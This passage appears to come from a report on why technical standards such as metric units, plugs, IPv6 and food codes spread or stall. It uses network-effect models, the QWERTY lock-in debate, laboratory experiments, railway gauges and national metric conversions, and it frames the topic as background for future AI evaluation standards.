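# Why some technical standards spread globally while others stall for decades, and what this means for AI evaluation and safety standards

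## What a technical standard is and how its spread is measured

A technical standard is a documented specification, measure or procedure meant for repeated use by many parties. Standards define the mass of a kilogram, the thread of a screw, the amount of pesticide that may remain on rice and the signals between a telephone and a mast. A few have spread to most of the world, including the metric system and TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic. Others took decades to come into use, or never did. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a design for a universal household plug in 1986, but travellers still need adapters. Governments and companies now want common standards for AI evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Nobody yet knows how far these standards will spread, and much of the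 evidence comes from the history of older ones.

Formal standards bodies define a standard narrowly. The *standard* entry (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, requires a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively* does not require consensus. It counts any written solution that is meant for common and repeated use and recognised by several parties. The old Microsoft Word file format was widely used in offices but never met the narrow definition. The broader definition suits a study of spread better because some of the most widely used specifications began inside one company. It still excludes unwritten customs, and the World Bank also excludes rules that a firm uses only internally, such as the size of a hamburger bun in a restaurant chain.

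Trade lawyers use "standard" only for something voluntary, and call a legally binding requirement a "technical regulation". The World Bank calls them voluntary and mandatory standards, which is easier to follow.

### Four kinds of standard

Units of measurement, such as the kilogram, give everyone the same scale. Interface standards let separately made things work together. Standard dimensions for freight containers, for example, let one crane lift containers from any owner. Safety standards set a level of protection or a way of reaching it, such as a residue limit in food. Management or process standards describe how an organisation should run its work. The best known is ISO 9001, which covers how a firm should set up a system for keeping quality consistent, tracking defects and collecting customers' complaints. Even if a lamp factory follows ISO 9001 faithfully, a buyer cannot learn from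 its certificate how bright the lamps are.

Other writers classify standards differently. The World Bank lists three main functions of standards (measurement, compatibility and quality) and puts both safety and management under quality. Swann (2010), in *The Economics of Standardization*, a report for the British government, lists eight purposes, including reducing needless variety. An older scheme by David and Greenstein, summarised in *Background of Standards Strategy*, divides standards into reference, minimum-quality and compatibility standards. Safety and management standards belong in separate categories because people check them in different ways. A laboratory can measure the residue in a sample of rice, while an auditor has to judge whether an organisation does what its manual prescribes.

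The kinds overlap. A plug standard makes the plug fit the socket and also keeps fingers away from live metal. But the distinction matters for spread because the reasons to adopt each kind differ. An interface standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. A residue limit on rice protects the person eating it regardless of what other people eat. But the grower pays to meet the limit and gets only part of the benefit, and the World Bank expects standards for harms of this sort to be mostly mandatory.

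### Who writes standards

Three long-established international bodies are central to standard-setting. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) dates from 1865 and is an organisation of governments. The IEC (1906) covers electrical technology, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1947) covers almost everything else; both are federations of national standards bodies. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* counts 20,953 standards produced by ISO, 7,617 by the IEC and 6,834 by the ITU. ISO seeks agreement first among experts and then among countries, which is slow but ought to produce standards that more countries can accept. Even so, high-income countries take part, on average, in 84% of ISO's active technical committees, and low-income countries in 7%.

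The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, is open to anyone, though in practice 80% of participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America. Participants make most decisions by email and look for "rough consensus", meaning broad agreement without unanimity. The IETF also expects working software before it settles a specification. It has issued 7,661 standards on about $7 million a year.

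The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the United Nations' food and health agencies have run since 1963, sets international food standards. Its output is largely numerical and includes more than 14,000 limits and provisions for pesticides, veterinary drugs, additives and contaminants. The World Bank reports that countries have set residue limits for 1,144 pesticides in rice, but Codex has set limits for only 66 of them, so governments have no international limit to follow for the rest.

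Regional bodies sit between the international and national levels. In mid-2023, about a third of the active standards of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) were word-for-word ISO texts. Some European standards become harmonised standards, which means that anyone who follows them is presumed to comply with EU law. The EU's AI Act also relies on this presumption.

In computing, much standards work has moved to consortia, groups of companies that write a specification together. Drawing on his career managing standards for Sun Microsystems, Netscape and Adobe, Cargill (2011) estimated in *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* that more than a hundred new consortia formed each year over two decades.

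A single firm can also set a standard without the approval of a recognised body, if enough customers buy its product. Economists call this a de facto standard, as opposed to a formal one. A de facto standard can later become formal, as Adobe's PDF did when ISO adopted it by consensus after it was already in wide use as a proprietary format. Since formal approval can cause a standard to spread or come only after it has spread, a historian studying a successful technology with an ISO number has to check which came first.

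### Four stages of adoption

When people say that a country or an industry has "adopted" a standard, they may mean any of four things. The first is publication, when a body or a firm has released the finished text. The second is legal adoption, when a statute, regulation or binding government policy requires the standard or refers to it. The third is use in practice, when factories, networks or laboratories work to it. The fourth is verified compliance, when someone has shown through testing, inspection or certification, which practitioners call conformity assessment, that the result meets the standard.

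Adoption statistics often measure little beyond the first stage of a standard's spread. The World Bank's *National Standards Bodies* (2025) surveyed 116 national standards bodies and found that those in high-income countries adopted an average of 510 ISO and IEC standards in 2024, against 116 in low-income countries. The medians were 433 and 18, so a few very active bodies pull up the low-income average. Adoption here means that the national body issued the international text as a voluntary national standard, which does not require any law or factory to change. The national text can also differ from the international one. The survey suggests that where countries lack the capacity to comply, low-income countries tend not to adopt the standard and richer ones tend to issue a weaker version. Two countries can therefore both report adoption but set different requirements for their producers.

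The Open Document Format shows that a standard can complete one stage and barely reach a later one. Sun Microsystems developed it as a file format for office documents, to compete with Microsoft Word. A consortium approved it, followed by ISO and the IEC, which completed the first stage, publication. It had partial success at the second stage, where Cargill credits it with some policy successes. It did poorly at the third, and in 2011 he described the format as rarely used, with Word and PDF still dominant. Word had become widely used in offices without the backing of a formal body, so a standard does not have to go through the stages in order.

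Verification is the easiest stage to overlook, partly because products that fail to meet some interface standards obviously don't work. A telephone that departs from the network's specification, for example, does not connect. With software, a loosely worded specification can let two firms both claim conformity and sell products that do not work together. Failures to meet safety standards can be invisible to buyers, who cannot tell by looking whether rice has too much pesticide on it. Someone therefore has to pay for laboratories, inspectors and a way to confirm that both are competent, a system that the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) calls quality infrastructure. Countries also disagree about whose checks count. An electronic product with the European CE mark cannot go on sale in China until it also meets the requirements of the Chinese CCC mark, which include separate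 tests and factory audits.

### What counts as spread

To compare cases, this report counts a standard as having spread when most of the parties it was written for use it. It counts a standard as stalled when the text has been ready for at least a decade but use remains low or is growing slowly. Both definitions concern the third stage, use in practice. The ten-year cutoff is arbitrary, and a cutoff of five or twenty years would reclassify some borderline cases. Speed and extent also need to be considered separately, since a standard that is very late may still be spreading.

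Any figure for uptake depends on what the observer counts. IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, is an example. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reported that 50.10% of Google's users reached its services over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the share had passed half. A few weeks later, APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, put the worldwide figure at 42% in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026). APNIC tests a sample of users in each economy through online advertisements and weights the results by each economy's number of internet users. The network engineer Randy Bush, in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026), pointed to a large internet exchange in Seattle where IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic.

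All three numbers can be right. In a reader comment on the APNIC article, Jordi Palet suggests that exchanges show so little IPv6 traffic because big content companies keep copies of popular videos inside internet providers' networks, so a film that thousands of people watch over IPv6 may cross an exchange only once. Palet also notes that Google's figures miss China. Bush admitted that he had not looked at other exchanges. Google's and APNIC's figures are the better evidence of how many people can use IPv6, and the answer is somewhere around 42 to 50%. Neither figure helps much in estimating how much of IPv4 an operator could switch off.

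A standard with few users can still be a success for its sponsor. Cargill argues that success has no agreed definition and has to be judged by what each participant wanted. The Open Document Format gained few users, yet it pushed Microsoft into submitting its own file format to ISO, which was one of Sun's aims. "Stalled" therefore describes only how widely a standard is used, not whether it was worth developing.

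### Why famous cases mislead

The standards people remember are an unrepresentative sample of those people tried to write. Cargill lists six ways a standards effort can fail. It may never start; the group may deadlock; the group may keep adding features until the market has moved on; the market may ignore the finished standard; products built to it may not work together; or, more debatably, companies may use an accepted standard to control a market. Only the last three leave a finished standard behind. By his account, most ideas are abandoned even earlier, in conversations between possible sponsors, before there is a committee or a draft. He relies on experience rather than a count, but it is hard to see how anyone could make one, since abandoned conversations are seldom archived.

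Missing records of failed standards can distort conclusions in either direction. Suppose sponsors propose 100 standards with government backing and 100 without, and ten in each group spread. Government-backed failures leave statutes and minutes, so a historian finds all 100 standards in that group. Private failures leave few records, so in the other group the historian finds the ten that spread and perhaps five that failed. Government backing then looks harmful, with ten successes in 100 compared with ten in 15, even though it made no difference. If archives instead kept records of the private failures and lost those of the government-backed ones, backing would look helpful.

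Historical cases can still show how a force affects a standard's spread, including what a law changed, who paid, and what happened to the old equipment, but they cannot give the odds that a new standard will spread. Comparisons within a case, such as between countries that faced the same standard at the same time and chose differently, are safer than comparisons between famous standards.

Four cases recur in later chapters, and the available figures for them measure different things, so the table cannot be used to rank them. For metric units, the firmest figure is membership of the Metre Convention, the treaty of 1875. Its bureau, the BIPM (2026), counted 67 member states in June 2026, then announced that Peru had joined on 11 August and Azerbaijan on 17 August, which makes 69. Membership is not yet universal, and BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) lists an October resolution on universal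 membership. Membership also does not show which units people use in daily life. The United States signed in 1875, for example, but its drivers still buy petrol by the gallon.

| Case | First agreement | Present uptake | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric units | 1875, Metre Convention | 69 states (August 2026) | Treaty membership, from BIPM notices; everyday use can differ |
| Household plugs | 1986, the IEC's universal plug | 2 countries: South Africa and, with changes, Brazil | Countries with a national standard based on the design |
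| Internet protocols (IPv6) | 1995, first specification | 50% or 42% (spring 2026) | Share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 (Ford); share of the world's internet users able to use it (APNIC) |
| Food safety codes | 1963, Codex Alimentarius Commission | Limits for 66 of the 1,144 pesticides that countries regulate in rice | How much the code covers (World Bank), not how many countries apply it |

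## Why adopters wait for one another

Network effects can be direct or indirect. Each new telephone subscriber benefits the others directly, as one more person to call. Personal computer owners benefit one another mostly indirectly, by attracting developers whose software makes everyone's machine more useful. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, also identify repair services as a source of network effects. Foreign cars sold slowly at first partly because buyers knew that few workshops could service them.

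Either way, an early adopter pays for the move at once and gets most of the benefit only if others follow.

### The adoption decision

Take an adopter on an old standard who is thinking of moving to a new one. Let n be the share of the other adopters already on the new standard, and let b be the network benefit of being compatible with all of them. If that benefit grows in proportion to the number of compatible users, the old standard gives the adopter b(1 − n) and the new one gives bn. The new standard may also be better in itself, by an amount q, and moving has a switching cost, c. The two choices are then worth:

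- staying: b(1 − n)
- switching: q + bn − c

Subtracting the first line from the second gives q + b(2n − 1) − c, and switching pays when this is above zero. The tipping point is the value of n at which it equals zero:

n = 1/2 + (c − q)/(2b)

With b = 10, q = 3 and c = 5, the tipping point is 1/2 + 2/20, or 60%. With no switching cost (c = 0), it is 1/2 − 3/20, or 35%. New firms have no old equipment to replace, so they face the lower tipping point and should adopt earlier than established users.

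| Share of others on the new standard | Value of staying | Value of switching, c = 5 | Value of switching, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −2 | 3 |
| 35% | 6.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 8 | 13 |

While everyone uses the old standard, each adopter has 10. If moving to the new standard takes 5 from each adopter, they each end up with 8, so the group is right to stay even though the new standard is better. If moving is free, each would end up with 13, so the group loses 3 per adopter by staying. In this model, the tipping point is above one half exactly when c is greater than q, which is also when the whole group would lose by moving. A high tipping point therefore doesn't indicate a problem. It is more worrying when a new standard would benefit everyone and needs only 35% adoption to tip, but never reaches that level.

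That can happen because nobody wants to go first. At n = 0, switching is worthwhile only if q − c exceeds b, meaning the adopter would want the new standard even with no one else on it. In practice adopters differ, and a few enthusiasts can lead the rest to switch. Suppose a tenth of adopters would switch alone, another tenth once 10% had switched, another once 20% had, and so on. Everyone eventually switches. But if the group waiting for 20% waits for 30% instead, adoption stops at 20%, even though the average adopter has hardly changed.

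The formula is meant for interface standards. If b is zero, as it roughly is for a residue limit on rice, the adopter only has to check whether q exceeds c and has no reason to wait for others.

### Waiting too long and moving too fast

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner worked out when adopters who want a new standard will still hold back. They showed that a better standard always wins if the adopters have the same preferences and all know it. With the numbers above and no switching cost, once one of two firms has moved, the other gets 0 by staying behind or 13 by following, so it will follow. The first firm can predict this, so it compares 13 with the 10 it has now and moves. With more firms, the same reasoning starts with the last firm to decide and works backwards.

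The argument fails when firms are unsure what the others want. Suppose the first firm suspects that the other's switching cost may be too high for it ever to follow. If the first firm switches alone, it gets 3. Switching first is worth the risk only if the chance of being followed is above 70%, since 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 3 = 10, the same as staying. If both firms want the new standard but each sees only a 60% chance that the other would follow, both stay on the old one. Farrell and Saloner called this "excess inertia".

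Talking to each other keeps firms from waiting for one another when both want to switch, but it can make the problem worse when they disagree. A firm that mildly prefers the old standard might reluctantly follow another firm that switches first. If it can state its preference beforehand, the other firm may decide not to switch.

Farrell and Saloner's later paper, *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), examines gradual transitions, in which the old standard already has an installed base of users. The first people to adopt the new standard bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility, because almost everyone they deal with still uses the old one. Later adopters would benefit from that sacrifice but have no way to compensate the early adopters for it.

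The opposite mistake, "excess momentum", is also possible. People who choose the new standard have no reason to count the loss to those they leave behind on a shrinking network. In the example with a switching cost of 5, once 60% of adopters have moved, the rest are better off following, and everyone ends up with 8 instead of the 10 they had before. *QWERTY is efficient* (2016), a theoretical paper, presents a model in which adopters choose at different times and the intrinsically worse network survives only when its survival is efficient. The only errors possible in the model are moves to the better network in which the losses exceed the gains. This result comes from a single model, but it is a reason not to assume that every slow transition is a failure.

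### Expectations and early chance

The formula assumes n is known, but equipment lasts for years, so buyers have to guess who else will be using it later. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer is willing to pay r + v(yᵉ), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer apart from any network and v(yᵉ) is the value of a network of the expected size yᵉ. Katz and Shapiro then look for expectations that come true, and there is often more than one set. If buyers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product and it does dominate, but a rival might have won if buyers had expected it to. Knowing every firm's costs and every buyer's tastes would therefore not be enough to predict the outcome.

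Sellers therefore try to influence what buyers expect. Saloner (1988), in *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization*, notes that a firm can announce a product before it is ready, so that buyers wait for it and a rival's installed base grows more slowly. Once users expect a format to keep losing ground, they and its suppliers avoid it, which makes it lose more ground. Saloner thinks this happened to Betamax, the videocassette format that lost to VHS. A temporary price cut can have lasting effects for the same reason, and Farrell and Saloner found that it can keep a new entrant out permanently.

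The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that chance can decide which technology wins, even if nobody thinks about the future. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), two kinds of adopter arrive in random order, each with a different favourite technology, and each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose adopters value their favourite by 3 extra points, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to it. At first everyone picks their favourite, so the lead shifts back and forth depending on who arrives. Once one technology is 4 adopters ahead, people who prefer the other one choose it too, and the lead can only grow. If the two kinds of adopter are equally common, it takes 16 adopters on average to reach that lead.

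Which technology wins then depends on the chance order in which adopters arrive. If the losing technology would have improved more with wide use, the market has ended up with the worse one. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer, describes a similar pattern in which random events can sway early competition between incompatible networks, and newcomers find it hard to enter once the market has tipped toward one.

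### The dispute over lock-in

The best-known example of such an accident is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to early machines whose type bars clashed when a typist struck neighbouring letters too quickly. Typists then learned QWERTY, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and the layout remained in use after the mechanical problem was gone. August Dvorak designed a rival keyboard in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments suggesting that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work, which would mean employers were passing up an easy gain.

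Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. They criticised the design of the Navy experiments and noted that Dvorak himself was apparently involved in them. They also cited a 1956 study for the General Services Administration, which buys office equipment for the US government. Typists retrained on Dvorak's layout needed about 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed, and after that they improved less than typists who had practised on QWERTY.

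Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about keyboards, but lock-in may still happen elsewhere. Their later work separates several things that people call by the same name. As Spulber (2008) summarises it in *Unlocking Technology*, a firm that plans its investments around machines it already owns depends on its past, but harmlessly. A choice can also be sensible on the information available and turn out badly. Neither is a market failure, which requires that a better path be available now and that people fail to take it. Farrell and Klemperer similarly distinguish whether the original contest between keyboards was a good test from whether switching would pay today. Switching would pay only if q exceeds c, and nobody has shown that it does for QWERTY.

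Spulber thinks lock-in is rare because adopters usually manage to coordinate. A few adopters can bargain directly. When there are too many for that, the firms selling the product have an incentive to coordinate them, or to make rival products work together so that buyers do not all need to choose the same one. He also argues that network effects matter only in communications, computing and some electronics, where interconnection is routine. He cites the European Commission's prediction that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its market, which he calls wildly inaccurate given the success of Adobe Flash and iTunes.

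The point about small groups is persuasive, since a few firms that know one another can make the kind of agreement that Farrell and Saloner's uncertain firms could not. The claim about sellers is weaker. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit buyers and sellers taken together. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) describes a case that fits this finding. In the late 1990s AOL, which had the largest instant messaging service in the United States, blocked rivals' attempts to connect to it, although the technical problems were small. Sellers coordinate buyers when they profit from it, but a market leader may profit more from keeping its rivals' customers cut off.

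### Laboratory experiments

Historical disputes about lock-in are hard to settle because nobody knows how the losing technology would have turned out. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters decide which option is better. In Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), groups of four people repeatedly chose between two "platforms", or marketplaces. Each group had two players of one type and two of another, rather like buyers and sellers. Players earned more when the other type joined their platform and less when someone of their own type did. Each market lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five periods, and players could choose between the two for the last ten.

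Hossain and Morgan's experiment had 80 participants and produced 60 markets, according to HKUST (2010), Hossain's university at the time. Every market tipped to one platform, and none to the worse one. When the better platform arrived late and charged the higher fee, it still reached 90% of the market after four periods. When the better platform had the head start, the newcomer won some customers for two periods and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

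The payoffs help to explain why the groups did so well. In one version of the experiment in *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014), players earned 9 points each if all four were on the better platform and 7 each if all were on the worse one. A player who left the worse platform alone earned only 1, but each player of the other type could then earn 7 by following and only 2 by staying. One player out of four was enough to start the move. A player whose attempt failed lost six points and could switch back in the next period, whereas a railway that has relaid its track cannot reverse the change so easily.

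Bozzo (2009) objected in a blog post that the experiment's payoffs leave out learning by use and the gradual build-up of complementary products, which make an established technology harder to dislodge over time. He thought it would be easy to choose payoffs closer to Arthur's that led quickly to lock-in.

Heggedal and Helland then showed that changing one payoff can keep players from settling on the better platform. They recruited 108 students in Norway and first repeated the original experiment, with nearly the same results. Next they raised the payoff for a player who was alone among their own type on a platform with both players of the other type, like the only seller facing two buyers. In one version, they raised it from 13 to 24 on the worse platform. No stable outcome of the game includes this payoff, so standard theory predicts that raising it will make no difference. But the better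 platform's share fell below 30% in the last ten periods. Players seem to have repeated whatever had paid well before, so occasional high payoffs on the worse platform kept drawing them back to it.

They also found that a head start for the worse platform lowered the probability that a player would choose the better one, by 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and by 11 with the altered ones, although the estimate for the original payoffs is less certain. Even so, the groups that failed did not agree on either platform, which is different from the lock-in David described. In the final round of markets, 27% of players with altered payoffs changed their choice from one period to the next, compared with 4% of players with the original ones.

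*Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) also found that when two platforms differ mainly in quality, markets tip to the more efficient one, even where theory allows both to survive. However, Heggedal and Helland note that in the study's treatments where the worse platform was the safer choice for someone unsure what others would do, the better platform's share stayed around 50 to 60%. All these experiments involve small groups making low-stakes, reversible choices. They are good evidence that a better standard can overcome a head start under those conditions, but weak evidence about adopters who must commit for decades.

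### Markets that never settle

Simcoe and Watson suggest that markets rarely tip completely to a single standard, although theorists expect network effects to push them that way. This is an informed impression, since nobody has systematically counted how often markets tip, and they chose their cases as illustrations. Their main contribution is to separate the reasons a market can stay divided.

One reason is splintering, in which many adopters choose independently and none gains by changing alone. Simcoe and Watson's 2016 draft, which Google helped to fund, gives an example in which three players each choose one of three standards. A player gets $2 for every player on the chosen standard, counting themselves, plus $3 if it is the one they like best. If all three choose their own favourites, each gets $5. Switching alone to another player's standard would reduce that to $4, so nobody switches.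 Yet if all three used the same player's favourite, two would get $6 and the third $9. If any one player publicly committed to their favourite, that would be enough to get the others to join them.

Most early American railways were local and their builders experimented, and in the 1860s there were at least 23 different gauges, or widths between the rails. New lines often matched their neighbours, which produced regions with a common gauge but no national network. Where two regions met, workers had to move freight from one train to another, which often took a day or more. Converters such as adjustable wheels only partly helped. By the 1880s two main gauges remained, and in May and June 1886 the southern railways converted about 13,000 miles of track to match the North.

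A cartel of southern rail and steamship companies organised the change. Railways deep in the South had little to gain, because they seldom exchanged traffic with the North, and they agreed only after the cartel convinced them that all their neighbours would convert. In the formula, this raised the share they expected to find on the new gauge to nearly 100%. The cartel also set freight rates, so its members could be confident of keeping the gains. Simcoe and Watson cite an estimate by the economist Daniel Gross that competing railways would have passed on some of the gain, and that prices would have been about 10% lower and traffic 9% higher on the routes he studied. It is uncertain whether competing railways would have managed to convert at all.

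Markets can also divide because a few sponsors each push their own design, which Simcoe and Watson call fragmentation. In early 1997 two incompatible types of faster modem, X2 and K56Flex, went on sale. A modem reached its full speed only if the customer's internet provider had bought the same type. By October just over half of providers had upgraded, but the largest, including AOL and AT&T, had not. Some smaller providers tried to stand out by choosing the type their local competitors had not. Sales became strong only after the ITU approved a common standard in September 1998. Buyers had been waiting to see which type would win, and the delay hurt both sponsors.

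AOL's messaging service is an example of forking, in which one side wants compatibility and the other does not. A better forum for reaching agreement would have achieved little, because AOL did not want to agree. In 2001 American regulators approved AOL's merger with Time Warner on condition that it open its user directory to rivals before offering advanced services such as video.

Finally, some markets stay divided because users would gain little from a single standard. The formula above assumes that each additional user adds the same benefit. Katz and Shapiro assume instead that the extra benefit shrinks towards zero as the network grows, which seems more realistic for many products. A phone with two million apps is not much more useful than one with a million. Apple's iOS and Google's Android have shared the American smartphone market roughly equally for years, while Windows Mobile, with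 far fewer users, disappeared.

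## Units of measurement and the role of legal compulsion

When adopters wait for one another, a government can end the wait by ordering them all to switch. Governments have repeatedly done this with units of measurement. Units have network effects, since a price per kilogram helps a shopper only if other shops also price by the kilogram. They also have an installed base of scales, machine tools, land records and the habits of people who learned the old units at school.

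### How the metric system spread

Eighteenth-century France had hundreds of local measures, and the lists of grievances its people drew up in 1789 are full of complaints about them. A law of 1795 replaced them with three linked units, the metre, litre and gram, and a set of prefixes that multiply or divide each by powers of ten. *The Social Life of Measures* (Vera, 2011), a study of the metric system in Mexico and the United States, calls the choice of decimals particularly radical, because most people had never used a decimal point.

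The metric system did badly in France at first. In 1812 Napoleon introduced a compromise between metric and customary measures, which left France without an exclusively metric system for a generation. A law of 1837 restored the metric units and made them compulsory from 1 January 1840. French armies had earlier carried the units into neighbouring territories. Most of these dropped them when the armies left, but the United Kingdom of the Netherlands, which included Belgium, adopted them for itself in 1816.

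The revolutionaries also decimalised the clock and the calendar, but both reforms failed. Vera argues that decimal time had to displace a single system that already worked, whereas metric units replaced a jumble of local measures that many people wanted to be rid of. In the adoption formula, q was large for the kilogram and close to zero for the decimal hour. The same reasoning applies to Britain and the United States. Britain reformed its own units in 1824. In 1836 Congress ordered a set of standard weights and measures for every American state, according to the official history of NIST, the US government's measurement institute. Both countries then had less to gain from a new system than France had in 1795.

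In 1875 seventeen states, including the United States, signed the Metre Convention. The treaty created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) to keep the reference metre and kilogram, against which national laboratories could compare their copies.

### Testing the claim about political breaks

Historians often observe that countries adopt the metric system after a revolution, a unification or independence. Vera's list of adoption dates for 196 countries allows a rough test of this. By his count, 125 countries chose the system as independent states, 38 received it under colonial rule, and 26 inherited it when they broke away from a metric country. Seven had not adopted it: the United States, Liberia, Myanmar and four Pacific island states. He dates each country's adoption to the year of its first law making metric units compulsory, even if nobody enforced that law until much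 later.

| Country | Metric units optional | First compulsory law, by Vera's dating | Political setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | – | 1795 | Revolution |
| Mexico | – | 1857 | New liberal constitution |
| Italy | – | 1861 | Unification |
| Germany | – | 1868 | Unification under way |
| Sweden | – | 1874 | No break |
| Russia | 1899 | 1918 | Revolution the year before |
| Japan | 1893 | 1951 | Allied occupation |
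| India | 1920 | 1954 | Seven years after independence |
| United Kingdom | 1864 | 1965 | No break |
| Australia | – | 1969 | No break |
| Canada | 1871 | 1970 | No break |
| United States | 1866 | None | – |

The pattern is real but weaker than it looks. Vera's breaks include revolutions, unifications, new constitutions, conquest and independence, a range so broad that a historian can find one near most dates. Many breaks also passed without a switch. Most Latin American countries became independent by the 1820s but did not go metric until between the 1850s and the 1890s. The United States did not switch after its revolution or its civil war.

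Trading partners seem to matter at least as much. Every British colony that became independent after 1945, except Myanmar, went metric, on average seven years after independence. But Britain decided to change in 1965, and Vera lists 27 voluntary adoptions between 1967 and 1971, nearly all in countries with British ties. Some of these countries, such as the Bahamas and Grenada, were not yet independent, while others, such as Canada, had governed themselves for generations. Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania changed by joint declaration in 1967, so none of them had to go first. Over the whole period, 62 of the 114 voluntary adopters with a metric neighbour switched within five years of a neighbour doing so.

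The list also suggests that permission alone achieves little. In 17 countries, metric units were optional before the date Vera gives for compulsion. The median gap between optional and compulsory use was 19 years, and in Greece it was 121. Vera found no country where a large part of the population gave up its customary measures before the government made metric units the only legal ones. But he does not measure use during the optional years, and "compulsory" is too strong a word for some of his cases. The British, Canadian and Australian governments all described their programmes as voluntary, so his dates for those countries mark the government's commitment to change.

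### Laws without enforcement

Mexico made the metric system compulsory in 1857 but began to enforce it only in 1896. In between, the country built railways and joined more export markets, and its government became able to tax and inspect. Enforcement met resistance in 1896, when Chatino villagers around Juquila, in the southern state of Oaxaca, rebelled against a new tax on small plots of land, which officials calculated in hectares, a unit the villagers did not know. The army crushed the revolt, but the state dropped the tax on small plots and banned schools in the area from teaching the metric system.

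The villagers had reason to distrust the new units. In the 1890s merchants across Mexico sold confused customers "pounds" of 400 grams, when the official pound was 460. Brazil adopted the metric system in 1862, and when the government started to enforce the law, crowds in the north-east smashed kilogram weights in the markets in 1874 and 1875. Historians usually call both risings tax revolts. Vera argues that measurement was a grievance in its own right, because officials and landowners used measures to decide what peasants owed and earned.

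By the 1980s, Mexico had adopted the metric system in law and in most of its trade, but some villages still used older units. A census that decade found coffee growers in Juquila using the quintal, which weighed 225.7 kg for one grade of coffee and 180.8 kg for another.

### What a switching date does

Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right is the clearest case of a compulsory date. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters rejected the change. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963, and the whole country changed sides at 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967.

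With the numbers from the earlier example (b = 10, q = 3, c = 5), an adopter who expects nobody else to switch gets 10 by staying and −2 by switching, and so stays. If everyone expects all the others to switch on a given day, n goes from 0 to 1, and the same adopter gets 0 by staying and 8 by switching. Setting a date takes the population past the tipping point in one step, without changing anyone's costs or preferences. It works equally well for a change that makes everyone worse off, as this one does by leaving them with 8 instead of 10.

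Sweden's switch to driving on the right was probably worthwhile, because Norway and Finland already drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. The switch was also unusually feasible. One government controlled all the roads, so it could stop traffic for a few hours. Workers could put up new signs in advance and cover them until the day. Drivers had a strong reason to comply, since anyone who stayed on the left would meet oncoming traffic. Converting a factory full of lathes built to inch dimensions is harder, because the owner cannot do it overnight and may have planned to use the lathes for another thirty years.

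### Australia's dates, sector by sector

A country can change its units of measurement one industry at a time instead of on a single national day. A dairy and a timber yard have little to do with each other, so each can change when it suits its own suppliers and customers. Australia converted to metric this way. A Senate committee recommended the change in 1968, Parliament passed the Metric Conversion Act in 1970, and a thirteen-member board helped each industry choose its own "M-day". Firms prepared while still trading in the old units, and the whole industry switched on that day.

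Australia's weather bureau moved to Celsius on 1 September 1972. It refused to publish both scales because experience abroad had shown that people then took longer to learn the new one, according to the notices reproduced in UK Metric Association's *Australian experience*. Road signs followed in July 1974. Workers had put covered metric signs beside the old ones, and within a month they had uncovered nearly all of them and removed the old signs. The publicity cost A$200,000, according to Metric Views' *50 years of metric road signs in Australia* (2024), and the board printed 2.5 million copies of "Motoring Goes Metric", a pamphlet that post offices and police stations gave out.

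Kevin Wilks's official history, quoted at length in Sven's *And Now for Something Completely Different*, describes the change as "largely voluntary". Apart from the 1970 Act, no new law forced it through, although governments did replace imperial units with metric ones in existing regulations. The government had already decided that industries would change, but they could choose when and how. Opponents put the cost at A$2.5 billion. Wilks answers that this would have been only $179 a person, spread over ten years. Sven adds that such figures probably included spending that the change didn't cause, perhaps on petrol pumps that needed replacing anyway. The dates in these accounts are a matter of record, but an official historian and a metric campaigner are both likely to tell a flattering story, and neither gives an independent estimate of the benefits.

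### Britain and Canada stop partway

Britain announced its change to metric in 1965, five years before Australia's Act, and still uses both systems. Its Metrication Board could only advise. In its 1980 report, the Board complained that its terms of reference did not let it argue for the change, and that successive governments had not done so either. It credited voluntary decisions with most of the progress in other sectors but found them much less effective in retailing.

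Waiting does the most harm in shops, where a grocer who changes alone looks expensive because a price per kilogram is 2.2 times the price per pound. British carpet shops began to price by the square metre in 1975, but two years later some large chains went back to the square yard, which made the same carpet look about 16% cheaper. A legally enforced common date for the change would have removed that advantage. European rules later pushed Britain further towards metric units, though its road signs still show miles. Ireland, which had used the same units and faced the same European rules, changed its speed limits to kilometres per hour in 2005, so European pressure cannot explain the difference between the two countries.

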